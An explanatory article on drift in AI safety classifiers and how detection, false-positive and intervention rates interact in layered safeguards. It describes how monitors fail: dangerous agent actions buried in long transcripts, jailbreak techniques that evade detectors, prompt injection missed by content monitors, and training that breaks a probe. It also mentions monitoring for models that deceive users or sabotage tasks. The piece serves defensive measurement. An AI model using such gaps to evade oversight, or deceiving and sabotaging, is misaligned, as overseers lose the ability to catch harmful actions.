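# Classifier drift and intervention rates in layered AI safety systems

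## Safety layers, interventions and classifier drift

A safety classifier is a program, usually a small AI model, that monitors the traffic of a larger AI system and labels it harmful or harmless. Developers add these classifiers to chatbots and coding agents to catch requests that the main model might answer when it should not. Classifier drift is a change over time in a deployed classifier's error rates, caused by changes in its inputs, the model it monitors or the classifier itself. A flag from the classifier triggers a separate response, such as a block or a warning. When the classifier flags a smaller share of harmful cases, more of them get no such response, and whether they cause harm depends on how the main model behaves.

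Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the misuse of Claude models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes it as a series of layers, each meant to catch attempts that got past the earlier ones. A layer is any component that can stop or change a harmful outcome: a classifier, a rule filter, the model's own training, or human review.

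### The path of a request

When someone types a question about a dangerous virus into a chat product, an input classifier checks it first. On Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the checks cover everything the model takes in, including memory, web search results and files, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, so an attached document can trigger a flag. Several classifiers can run at once, each checking for its own type of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned for the job, so a classifier can be closely related to the model it protects. Some systems split the check into two stages, with a classifier that uses little compute passing doubtful cases to one that uses more.

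If nothing fires, the question reaches the main model, whose training to refuse harmful requests is itself a safety layer. A model failure occurs when the model produces the harmful output or action and no other layer has intervened. How often this happens depends heavily on the situation. When Anthropic tested its models on conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried a clear risk, but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios. The multi-turn set also mixed cases of varying severity, so length is not the only difference between the two, and an inappropriate answer is not necessarily harmful. Anthropic ran both tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model normally reads before a conversation, so the figures describe the model alone and not the finished product.

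An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, and can flag it before the user has seen a word or halfway through a paragraph. If the flag comes partway through and the developer has set up Anthropic's automatic fallback, the partial answer stays on the screen and a less capable model continues from it (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). A late flag still counts as a detection, even though the user has already seen part of the answer.

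The last layer is review after the fact. Anthropic notes that offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they are not bound by the same limits on delay and computing power. Anthropic also uses hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together. Some misuse, such as an automated influence campaign, looks innocent one message at a time and may be visible only in the combined summaries. Later review cannot stop the original answer, but it can lead the developer to close an account, and it shows the developer what the other layers let through.

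### What a flag triggers

An intervention is any action that a flag triggers, and some interventions are much milder than a block. If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to generate spam or malware, Anthropic can let the conversation continue but add instructions to the system prompt that steer the answer away from harm. The company's self-harm classifier on Claude.ai detects possible suicidal thoughts and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it fires, a banner appears with helplines and other human support, but the banner does not determine the wording of the model's answer. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the contacts.

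A stronger intervention is to hand the request to another model. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, a flag for offensive cybersecurity can send the request to the older Opus 4.8, which has its own safety systems and may still block it. The system blocks a request outright if it is flagged as an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. If a user has turned off automatic switching, a flag that would have caused a handover pauses the conversation instead. The same classifier verdict can therefore lead to different interventions, depending on this setting.

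Other flags go to human reviewers. If a user says in a conversation that they are under 18, Anthropic's classifiers mark it for review, and the company disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. Anthropic's actions against accounts range from warnings to termination, and it advises businesses that build on its models to warn, throttle or suspend users who repeatedly violate the rules.

The published totals for such measures are large but hard to interpret. Anthropic reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The bans cover every kind of policy violation, including use from unsupported regions, so they do not measure what the safety classifiers did. The reversals equal about 11% of the appeals, but this is not an error rate for the bans, because the number of appeals was only about 3.5% of the number of bans and people who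 appeal are not a random sample of those banned.

The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by all traffic, whether or not the flagged cases were harmful. One case can yield two interventions, because a user who switches back to Opus 5.5 after a handover may trigger the same classifier again with the original request, which is still in the conversation. Bricken and colleagues note that a classifier block and a refusal by the model reach the developer's software with the same stop reason, "refusal", and that a separate category field identifies the classifier. A developer who simply counts refusals will therefore add the two layers together. A harmless request that gets no answer is a false refusal whichever layer caused it, so the difference hardly matters to the user.

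### Error rates and an invented example

A hypothetical chat service handles 10 million conversations a week. The prevalence, or share of conversations that are harmful, is 0.1%, which is 10,000 a week. One classifier reads every conversation, and each flag triggers exactly one intervention. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Invented example, one week | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
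|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,500 correct flags | 500 misses | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 false flags | 9,980,010 correct passes | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 19,490 interventions | 9,980,510 | 10,000,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, here 9,500 out of 10,000, or 95%. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate, here 5%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags, here 9,990 out of 9,990,000, or 0.1%. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so a change in prevalence does not by itself alter any of them.

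The intervention rate counts interventions on both harmful and harmless conversations. It is 19,490 out of 10 million, or about 0.19%. Slightly more than half of those interventions fall on harmless conversations, even with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, because the service has 999 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

A classifier's false negatives are easily confused with its false positives. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, and in a preliminary test it flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* carries a correction explaining that the remaining 5.2% were harmful conversations labelled benign, not benign ones labelled harmful. The distinction matters in a layered system because the next layer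 has to catch any harmful request the classifier misses, whereas a false positive inconveniences a legitimate user, such as a physics student.

That test also shows how much a laboratory figure can differ from performance on live traffic. The classifier labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly, and the three percentages are consistent only if roughly 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that the set had more than 300 prompts, all synthetic. If there were 300, about 220 were harmful and the classifier missed about eleven of them. That is enough harmful prompts for a rough estimate of the detection rate, but the 80 or so harmless ones are too few for a reliable estimate of the false-positive rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless text would make no errors on 80 such prompts almost half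 the time. On the invented service, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean 99,900 false flags a week instead of 9,990.

### How error rates change

A detection rate depends on both the classifier and the cases it is applied to, so it can change when either changes. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the overall effectiveness of its safeguards "may shift dynamically" as attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

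One cause of classifier drift is requests unlike those in the classifier's training data. Some come from ordinary users with new habits, and others from people looking for a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around the safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards report cautions that classifier-guarded systems were not yet standard when its testers attacked them, and that jailbreakers would probably develop techniques against them. It adds that defenders will improve too, but does not predict which side will gain the advantage. A detection rate measured before launch is therefore at best an initial estimate of the rate in use.

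The detection rate can also fall without any new kinds of input, because the mix of familiar ones changes. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful conversations on the invented service are plainly worded and 1,000 are disguised, and that the classifier catches 98% of the plain ones and 68% of the disguised ones. It catches 9,500 in total, or 95%. If the disguised conversations grow to 3,000 and the plain ones shrink to 7,000, it catches 8,900, or 89%, even though its detection rate for each kind is unchanged.

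A change in the mix of traffic can instead increase false positives. After events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, Anthropic found that its nuclear classifier was flagging some conversations that were only about the news. Hierarchical summarization later correctly identified them as harmless. This is good evidence that the traffic a deployed classifier handles can change, but Anthropic reports no resulting drop in detection. A rise in the prevalence of harmful conversations is also not drift in itself. If harmful conversations on the invented service doubled to 20,000 and the classifier still caught 95%, misses would double to 1,000 with the error rates unchanged.

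Replacing the underlying model can also cause drift. An output classifier checks the model's text, and a new model may write differently or supply details that its predecessor lacked. Anthropic therefore commits to reconsidering its safeguards before it deploys a model with significantly different capabilities or behaviour. The standard for what counts as harmful can also change. Opus 5 does not pass biology questions to another model, but the more capable Opus 5.5 passes dual-use requests, which involve knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons, to Opus 5 in areas such as virology. An old classifier used with a stronger model could miss more harmful content under the new standard even if it makes the same errors as before.

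Finally, the developer may change the policy or the classifier. When Claude Fable 5 launched, the system blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules that define prohibited content, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Biology-related handovers to the less capable model fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no detection rate for either version. The 85% fall alone doesn't show whether detection changed, and it may not have if nearly all the lost handovers were false positives. Anthropic made this change deliberately and does not call it drift, but it is included here because the layers behind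 a classifier receive whatever it lets through, whether or not anyone intended the change.

A classifier that is switched off is a different problem from one that has drifted. Anthropic treats an outage of its output classifiers that lets harmful queries through as a separate case, somewhat like a period when a universal jailbreak is available, but worse. Sometimes the check never ran at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that biological-weapons classifiers were inactive on contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Retraining can restore a classifier that has drifted, but it does nothing for traffic that bypasses the classifier, and tests on the traffic that does pass through it may show no problem.

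How does a lower detection rate change the number of interventions and which cases they reach? How much more harm results despite the model's own training and the remaining safety layers?

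## How a classifier's detection rate falls

Most classifiers give each conversation a score, and the system flags the conversation if its score passes a fixed threshold. The detection rate falls when harmful conversations that would once have scored above the threshold now score below it, or when a growing share of harmful conversations belongs to a type that has always scored low.

### A change in the underlying model

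Some classifiers work on numbers inside the main model instead of on text. A language model turns each message it processes into long lists of numbers, known as embeddings or activations, and a developer can train a very small classifier, called a probe, on those lists. Running a probe takes almost no extra computation because the main model has already produced the numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and classifies the message as harmful if the total is high. If the developer installs a new model but keeps the old probe, the same message produces different numbers and a different total.

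Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this situation by adding artificial disturbances to embeddings, without updating the models that produced them. They took 10,000 comments, half toxic and half harmless, from Civil Comments, a public collection of news-site comments that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity. Two small Qwen models, a base model with 0.6 billion parameters and an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion, turned each comment into an embedding of 896 or 1,024 numbers. The researchers rescaled these numbers so that their squares summed to one. They trained a linear probe on 70% of the comments, then disturbed the embeddings of the test comments and applied the unchanged probe.

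The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 100% for a perfect ranking and 50% for random scoring, and it does not depend on the threshold. Without disturbance, the probes reached 85% to 90%. A disturbance below 0.01 lowered the AUC only slightly, but above 0.02 the AUC was close to 50% and stayed there as the disturbance grew.

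The probe's confidence hardly reflected this. Average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong verdicts had a confidence above 0.8. Random noise pushes a comment's total up or down, often onto the wrong side of the threshold, but it does not pull totals towards the threshold, where confidence is lowest. The formula that converts totals into confidence therefore gives a total far on the wrong side the same near-certainty as one equally far on the correct side.

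Sahoo and colleagues' description of a disturbance of 0.02 as about 1 degree of rotation, or 2% of the embedding's length, fits only some of their tests. In the version with random noise, they add an independent random number with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 coordinates. The noise has a total length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.60, which is 60% of the embedding's length. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it changes the embedding's angle by the arctangent of 0.60, about 31 degrees. The figure of 1 degree is correct for a second version, which adds one fixed vector of length 0.02 to every embedding. A third version rotates the embedding by slightly under 2 degrees.

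Adding the same vector to every embedding should barely change the AUC, because it changes every comment's score by the same amount and so leaves the ranking intact, apart from a tiny effect of the rescaling. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report AUCs of roughly 46% to 52% for all three versions at the largest disturbance, and their equations do not explain why. Until someone reproduces the fixed-vector result, the experiment is good evidence that heavy random noise ruins a linear probe but weak evidence that a 1-degree shift does.

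Random noise also probably doesn't resemble a model update. Noise moves each comment in its own direction, whereas an update changes the weights used to process every comment, so similar comments tend to move together. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and list the size of drift in production as an open question.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes on real model updates. He trained probes on four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One successor was the developer's own chat version, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 samples curated with R1. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 requests in which safe and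 unsafe questions share the same alarming words, so a probe cannot succeed by relying on keywords alone.

In the reasoning models, the activations for a given prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with those in the base model, or angles of about 16 to 38 degrees, comparable to the 31 degrees in the noise experiment. But across all eight successors, the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of 2,474 prompts. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, and the amount of rotation did not predict the change in AUC. The AUC therefore depends less on how far the embeddings move than on whether harmful and harmless messages get mixed together.

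This result is reassuring about the ranking, but a deployed probe also has a threshold. If an update lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but the old threshold would flag fewer harmful prompts. Tsatsos did not set out to measure that loss, so a developer who reuses a probe still has to check its detection rate at the threshold in use.

Other work shows when reusing a probe is riskier. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship carried over between base models and their finished versions with little loss when they used the activations at the text itself. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, they carried over only partly, and for one model on one set of newspaper extracts hardly at all. These probes detected authorship rather than harm, but the result may also apply to the probe in the noise experiment, which used the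 last position too. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B against a fixed probe. The training shifted the model's activations across the probe's boundary, so the probe stopped working. Probes that the researchers kept refitting did not fail in this way. An update that uses a probe's outputs as a training signal is therefore far more likely to break the probe than an ordinary update.

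Sahoo and colleagues found that toxic and harmless comments were less cleanly separated in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, which they attribute to alignment training. But the instruction-tuned model was also almost seven times as large, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training. Sahoo and colleagues also want developers to retrain the classifier at every model update. Tsatsos's results suggest that a developer could test the old probe first and retrain only if it fails.

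### Longer inputs

A classifier that is itself a language model can work directly on the text, without relying on another model's embeddings, but it can still do worse as the text gets longer. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and earlier tests of such classifiers rarely used transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens.

Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), tested how transcript length affects detection by three frontier models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. They used transcripts from MonitorBench, a benchmark in which a coding agent takes a subtly dangerous step, here disabling a firewall. They added long stretches of harmless work from other coding sessions before these transcripts and asked each model whether the result contained a harmful action. The models missed the same dangerous step 2 to 30 times as often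 after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as in the original transcript.

The range is wide, and a ratio doesn't show the miss rate on short cases. A model that misses 1% of short cases would still detect 98% of long ones if its misses doubled, but only 70% if they increased thirtyfold. The models answered only true or false, and the researchers adjusted the instructions until each model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they did not measure the false-positive rates more precisely than that. Comparing one model at two lengths is therefore more reliable than ranking the three models.

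Martin and Roger also inserted an obvious harmful command at different points in a long clean transcript, and the models missed it most often when it was in the middle. In the subtler firewall cases, detection fell to 5% for a model that answered without extended reasoning when 500,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the dangerous step and 100,000 came after it. Detection by Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also fell, but far less.

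They tried several remedies, and each helped only in some conditions:

- More reasoning before the verdict usually increased detection, though GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget on the padded firewall cases.
- Reminders after each of the agent's actions to look for harmful behaviour helped with obvious commands. They did not help with the subtle cases when 300,000 tokens of harmless activity lay on either side.
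- Running the classifier repeatedly during the session gave it a chance to assess the dangerous step while that step was still recent. More frequent runs detected more, at the cost of more computing.
- Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on transcripts with artificial one-line attacks greatly improved detection of very similar attacks, but brought no statistically significant gain on the padded firewall cases. Fine-tuning on a substitute task, checking invented company logs against a policy, made those cases worse.

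Detection improves when the classifier runs earlier, which indicates that the models can recognize many of these actions but miss them among the surrounding text. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) also found that models' performance fell as the input grew, often unevenly, even on deliberately simple tasks such as copying out a series of repeated words.

The decline is not universal, however. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as monitors on artificial agent sessions that were lengthened from 2 turns to 64. Two of them, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points, and the short-session results did not indicate which models would fail. The average over all seven shows a smooth, moderate decline that describes none of them well, so developers have to measure the effect of length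 on the particular model they use.

Probes can also miss harmful requests in long inputs. A common design averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful request of 1,000 tokens scores +4 per token and the 899,000 tokens of ordinary code around it score −1 each. The whole input then averages −0.99, almost the same as the code alone.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found losses of this size at Google DeepMind. They tested classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, first on short prompts of under 10,000 tokens and then on harmful requests embedded in very long inputs full of code. An averaging linear probe missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones. A more elaborate attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10.0% of the short attacks and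 87.9% of the long ones. An attention probe trained on data including long examples missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, so length alone does not defeat this type of probe. The short and long sets contained different harmful requests, which could explain a difference of a few points but hardly one of 80.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model prompted to classify the text, went from 11.4% to 55.4%. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones. These results rule out a single correction factor for length. They do not contradict Martin and Roger, who used other models and a subtler kind of harm.

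### A shift in the traffic mix

A growing share of long conversations can lower the overall detection rate just as a growing share of disguised ones did on the invented service. Suppose that the classifier there catches 95% of short harmful conversations and 60% of long ones. When 5% of the harmful conversations are long, the overall rate is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%.

When 40% are long, it is

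0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 60% = 81%.

With 10,000 harmful conversations a week, the number the classifier misses rises from 675 to 1,900. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of long conversations lowers the detection rate by 3.5 points, because that rate is 35 points lower for long conversations than for short ones.

The detection rate depends on the mix of short and long sessions among harmful conversations, which a developer cannot observe directly. The mix across all traffic is easy to count, but it may differ. If the people who misuse the service mostly do so through coding agents, long sessions could make up 10% of total traffic and 40% of harmful traffic. A fixed test set will not show a change in the harmful mix either. If 5% of its harmful examples are long, the measured detection rate will stay at 93.25% however users behave.

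The table below repeats the calculation with the detection rates that Kramár and colleagues measured for short and long attacks. The two mixes of attacks are hypothetical.

| Classifier | Short attacks | Long attacks | Overall, 5% long | Overall, 40% long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 93.9% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.6% | 44.6% | 86.4% | 71.0% |
| Attention probe, short training data | 90.0% | 12.1% | 86.1% | 58.9% |
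| Linear probe | 86.3% | 0.9% | 82.0% | 52.1% |

The four classifiers' detection rates are within about five points of each other when all attacks are short, but the gap between the best and the worst is 40 points when 40% of attacks are long. Many of the long inputs in these tests were close to a million tokens, so the table probably overstates how far detection would fall in a service with moderately long conversations. Detection also varies with the type of attack. The linear probe missed 63% of attacks that developed over several turns and 70% of known jailbreaks, so its overall detection rate would fall if either type made up a larger share of attacks.

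### New attacks, new harms and new versions

Users also change what they write. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used ten months of data from 2023, with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to detect jailbreaks using the first month's data, then left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Detection fell by only about five points, from 99.8% to 94.5%, but roughly 27 times as many jailbreaks got past the detector.

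The timeline is partly a simulation. For most of the jailbreaks, the researchers had no record of daily use, so they sampled prompts from a public website based on each prompt's vote count and how quickly it was gaining votes. The harmless prompts came from real conversations. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so the decline reflects changes in which jailbreaks were popular rather than deliberate evasion. The data are from 2023, so the exact speed of the decline probably does not apply to current services.

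A new jailbreak technique can lower the detection rate much faster. Piet and colleagues retrained one version of their detector every week, and it caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in their data at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They then tested it on jailbreaks generated by two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, which were unlike the human-written ones in the data. Of the prompts that drew a harmful answer from the test model, the detector caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. Weekly retraining had kept the detector up to date with gradual change but gave it little protection against new techniques.

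Sometimes the kind of harm is new as well. When a chat product gains access to email or the web, it is exposed to prompt injection, in which an outside document contains instructions that the model follows as if they came from the user. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors that look for harmful content in the model's input with monitors that assess the model's actions. On prompt injection, the content-based monitors had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance, while the action-based ones reached 0.99. An injected instruction to forward a file can contain no harmful content, and is harmful because the user never asked for it. A content classifier that worked well in the chat product would therefore miss most such cases as soon as the new feature launched, although its detection rate on the old harms might not change.

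Probes can fail in a similar way when the subject changes. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) concerns probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They did poorly on types of task that were missing from their training, even though a probe trained on the new task could do well. The activations contained the information, but it was related to the answer differently. This doesn't establish that harm probes behave the same way, though nothing in the mechanism is specific to correctness.

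There is less evidence about changes in language. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) lists mixing languages within a text as one of the changes that can make live traffic differ from a classifier's reference data. However, he measures how quickly an alarm reacts to altered scores and gives no detection rate before and after such a change. The nuclear classifier that began to flag conversations about the news is a documented example of the effect of a change in topic, but it covers only false positives.

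A classifier's detection rate can also fall when its model is replaced, even by a newer or larger one. Kramár and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro the same classification prompt. Pro missed 16.0% of the short attacks, compared with 8.6% for Flash, and 33.9% of attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 20.7%. It also wrongly flagged fewer harmless security questions, 6.7% compared with 14.1%. Pro evidently applied a stricter standard for what counts as an attack. A developer who switched from Flash to Pro and looked only at complaints from legitimate users would see an improvement, even though misses on short attacks had nearly doubled. The study compared the models on a test set and did not observe an actual switch, but the same could happen on a live service, including when a provider serves a model version that the developer did not request.

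A version change can also break the connection between the classifier and the software around it. Reasoning models use tokens on hidden reasoning before they answer, so a limit that was more than enough for an ordinary model may cut them off before they produce a verdict. Leong gave three such models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a limit of 16 tokens, and none of them returned a valid score in 100 attempts. The software then replaced the empty answer with a default score, and if that default means "safe", the detection rate is zero. With o3, half of the simple harmless prompts received a valid score at 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with an added attack string needed 117. A developer who tests a limit of 80 tokens on ordinary messages could therefore get valid scores for nearly all of them and still get none for many harmful messages. The harmful prompts were also longer, so length rather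 than content may explain the difference.

### Sudden, gradual and silent changes

A new main model, classifier version or token limit takes effect on a particular day, and the developer normally knows the date and can run the same labelled test before and after. Longer conversations, a shifting traffic mix and new jailbreak trends tend to build up over weeks or months, with no obvious time to test. These changes can also happen faster. A feature that lets users upload entire code repositories could change the share of long conversations within days, and an unfamiliar attack technique can defeat a detector that had remained effective through gradual change.

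Of all these causes, a shift in the traffic mix changes the scores least. Short and long conversations each score as they did before, and the distribution of scores over the whole service may hardly change. On the invented service, the share of harmful conversations that are long rises from 5% to 40%, but this affects only 3,500 conversations out of 10 million, or 0.035% of traffic, which is too few to show up in any average over all users.

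Random noise in the embeddings lowers average confidence much less than accuracy, and the classifier still makes most of its errors with high confidence. When jailbreaks changed slowly, Piet and colleagues found that the lowest score any jailbreak received each day declined gradually along with the detection rate. A developer can calculate that score only after someone has identified the jailbreaks, which limits its use as a warning. The true-or-false classifiers in the long-transcript tests give no confidence score to monitor. A token limit that is too low is easier to notice because it produces many identical default scores.

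Statistical alarms can detect some changes in the scores a classifier gives to live traffic, but they don't measure how many cases it misses. Leong notes that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until labels for real cases arrive, which may take days or weeks.

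## From detection rate to intervention rate

The number of interventions is the easiest figure to watch for signs of classifier drift, because a developer's logs show interventions immediately and don't show misses. But the number is hard to interpret because it includes both correct and false flags, and because it falls both when users send fewer harmful requests and when the classifier detects a smaller share of them.

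### What a change in the count can mean

Every flag on the invented chat service triggers one intervention, so the intervention rate equals the share of conversations that the classifier flags. Harmful conversations contribute the prevalence times the detection rate. Harmless ones, which make up the rest of the traffic, contribute their share times the false-positive rate:

intervention rate = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

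With the original figures this gives

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.001949,

or 19,490 interventions in 10 million conversations. If the detection rate falls to 80%, the first product shrinks from 0.00095 to 0.0008 and the total to 0.001799, or 17,990 interventions. The count has fallen by only 7.7%, but misses have risen from 500 to 2,000.

The count changes so little because about half of the interventions were already false flags. Even if the classifier stopped detecting harmful conversations, it would still produce 9,990 interventions a week, 51% of the original number.

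A change in the false-positive rate affects the number of interventions much more than an equal change in the detection rate, because the false-positive rate applies to 999 times as many conversations. A fall of one percentage point in the detection rate removes 100 interventions a week, which a rise of one thousandth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate would offset. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.115% while detection fell to 80%, the weekly count would change by only one intervention. An update to the main model could plausibly cause both changes at once.

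| Invented example, one week | Harmful conversations | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Interventions | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 19,490 | 500 |
| Detection falls | 10,000 | 80% | 0.1% | 17,990 | 2,000 |
| Detection falls, false positives rise | 10,000 | 80% | 0.115% | 19,489 | 2,000 |
| Detection falls, harmful traffic grows | 11,877 | 80% | 0.1% | 19,490 | 2,375 |
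| Harmful traffic shrinks | 8,419 | 95% | 0.1% | 17,990 | 421 |

Growth in harmful traffic can hide a drop in detection just as well as extra false positives can, and it leaves even more misses. The same fall to 17,990 interventions can come from a classifier that misses four times as much harmful traffic or from users misbehaving less.

A drop of 1,500 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the conversations are independent, random variation in the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 140. A developer who saw the drop could be confident that something had changed, but would not know whether it was the classifier, the users or the subjects in the news.

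Reviewers can narrow this down by checking a sample of the flags. On the invented service, they would find that correct flags had fallen from 9,500 to 8,000 while false flags had stayed at 9,990, which rules out a change in the false-positive rate. But the number of correct flags depends on the product of prevalence and detection rate, and the developer also needs labels for some unflagged conversations to separate the two.

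### Estimating prevalence from flags

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The standard correction carries the names of Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening. It follows from the intervention-rate formula. Moving the false-positive rate to the other side and dividing gives

estimated prevalence = (intervention rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

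At the starting point of the invented example, this is (0.001949 − 0.001) ÷ (0.95 − 0.001) = 0.001, which is the true prevalence.

The correction needs the classifier's current error rates, and a developer usually has only those from the last test. Suppose that detection has fallen to 80% but the developer still enters 95%. The estimate is then

(0.001799 − 0.001) ÷ (0.95 − 0.001) ≈ 0.000842,

or about 8,420 harmful conversations a week when there are actually 10,000. If the developer goes on to estimate misses as 5% of that figure, the result is 421, down from 500. A weekly report based on these numbers would show harmful traffic down by 16% and fewer misses than before, in a week when actual misses had quadrupled.

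With the correct detection rate of 80%, the formula gives 0.001 again. When the false-positive rate is small, using the old detection rate gives roughly the true prevalence multiplied by the ratio of the new detection rate to the old one, here 80/95. If the false-positive rate has also risen to 0.115%, the two errors cancel and the estimate comes out at the correct 10,000 harmful conversations, which the developer would take as confirmation that nothing had changed.

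The estimate is also sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate when harm is rare. If the developer believed the classifier wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%, the formula would give a negative prevalence. It takes about 170,000 labelled harmless conversations to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.015 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect the change in the example.

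### From a flag to an action

On many services a flag only starts a process. A second classifier checks what the first one flagged, a human reviewer reads what remains, and someone then acts on the account. A harmful case leads to action only if it passes every stage, so the overall detection rate is a product:

share of harmful cases acted on = first classifier's detection rate × share of those that the second classifier confirms × share of those that the reviewer confirms × share of those that lead to action

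Suppose that the invented service replaces its single classifier with such a chain.

| Invented example, harmful conversations | Share passed on | First classifier at 95% | First classifier at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first classifier | 95% or 80% | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Confirmed by the second classifier | 90% | 8,550 | 7,200 |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 90% | 7,695 | 6,480 |
| Acted on | 95% | 7,310 | 6,156 |

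Each stage after the first catches at least 90% of the harmful cases that reach it, but the whole chain acts on only 73% of all harmful cases, or 62% after the first classifier drifts. The later stages exist to remove false flags. They cannot recover cases the first stage missed, so each one can only lower the detection rate or leave it unchanged.

Each rate in the product applies only to the cases that the previous stage passed on, so it can change even if the stage itself does not. Take the earlier mix of 9,000 plainly worded and 1,000 disguised harmful conversations, where the first classifier catches 98% of the plain ones and 68% of the disguised ones. Suppose the second classifier confirms 95% of the plain ones that reach it and 50% of the disguised ones. It then confirms 91.8% of all the harmful conversations flagged by the first. If the mix shifts to 7,000 plain and 3,000 disguised,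 the first classifier's detection rate falls from 95% to 89%, and the second's confirmation rate falls from 91.8% to 84.7%. The share of harmful conversations caught by both falls from 87.2% to 75.4%, a drop of nearly twelve points, compared with six for the first classifier alone.

A good second stage makes the count easier to interpret. Suppose it removes all but one in 185 of the false flags. Reviewers on the invented service then receive 8,550 harmful conversations and only 54 harmless ones. When the first classifier's detection rate drifts to 80%, their caseload falls by 15.7%, almost exactly in proportion to detection. A rise in the false-positive rate to 0.115% would add just eight cases, far too few to hide the drop, but growth in harmful traffic could still hide it.

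The factor of 185 comes from a multi-stage review process that Anthropic runs on its own staff's use of its models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes the process, based on the company's August 2026 Risk Report. AI monitors check logged sessions after the fact for signs that a model is deceiving its user or sabotaging its task. A second stage filters out common false positives, and researchers then read about 50 of the most concerning sessions a week.

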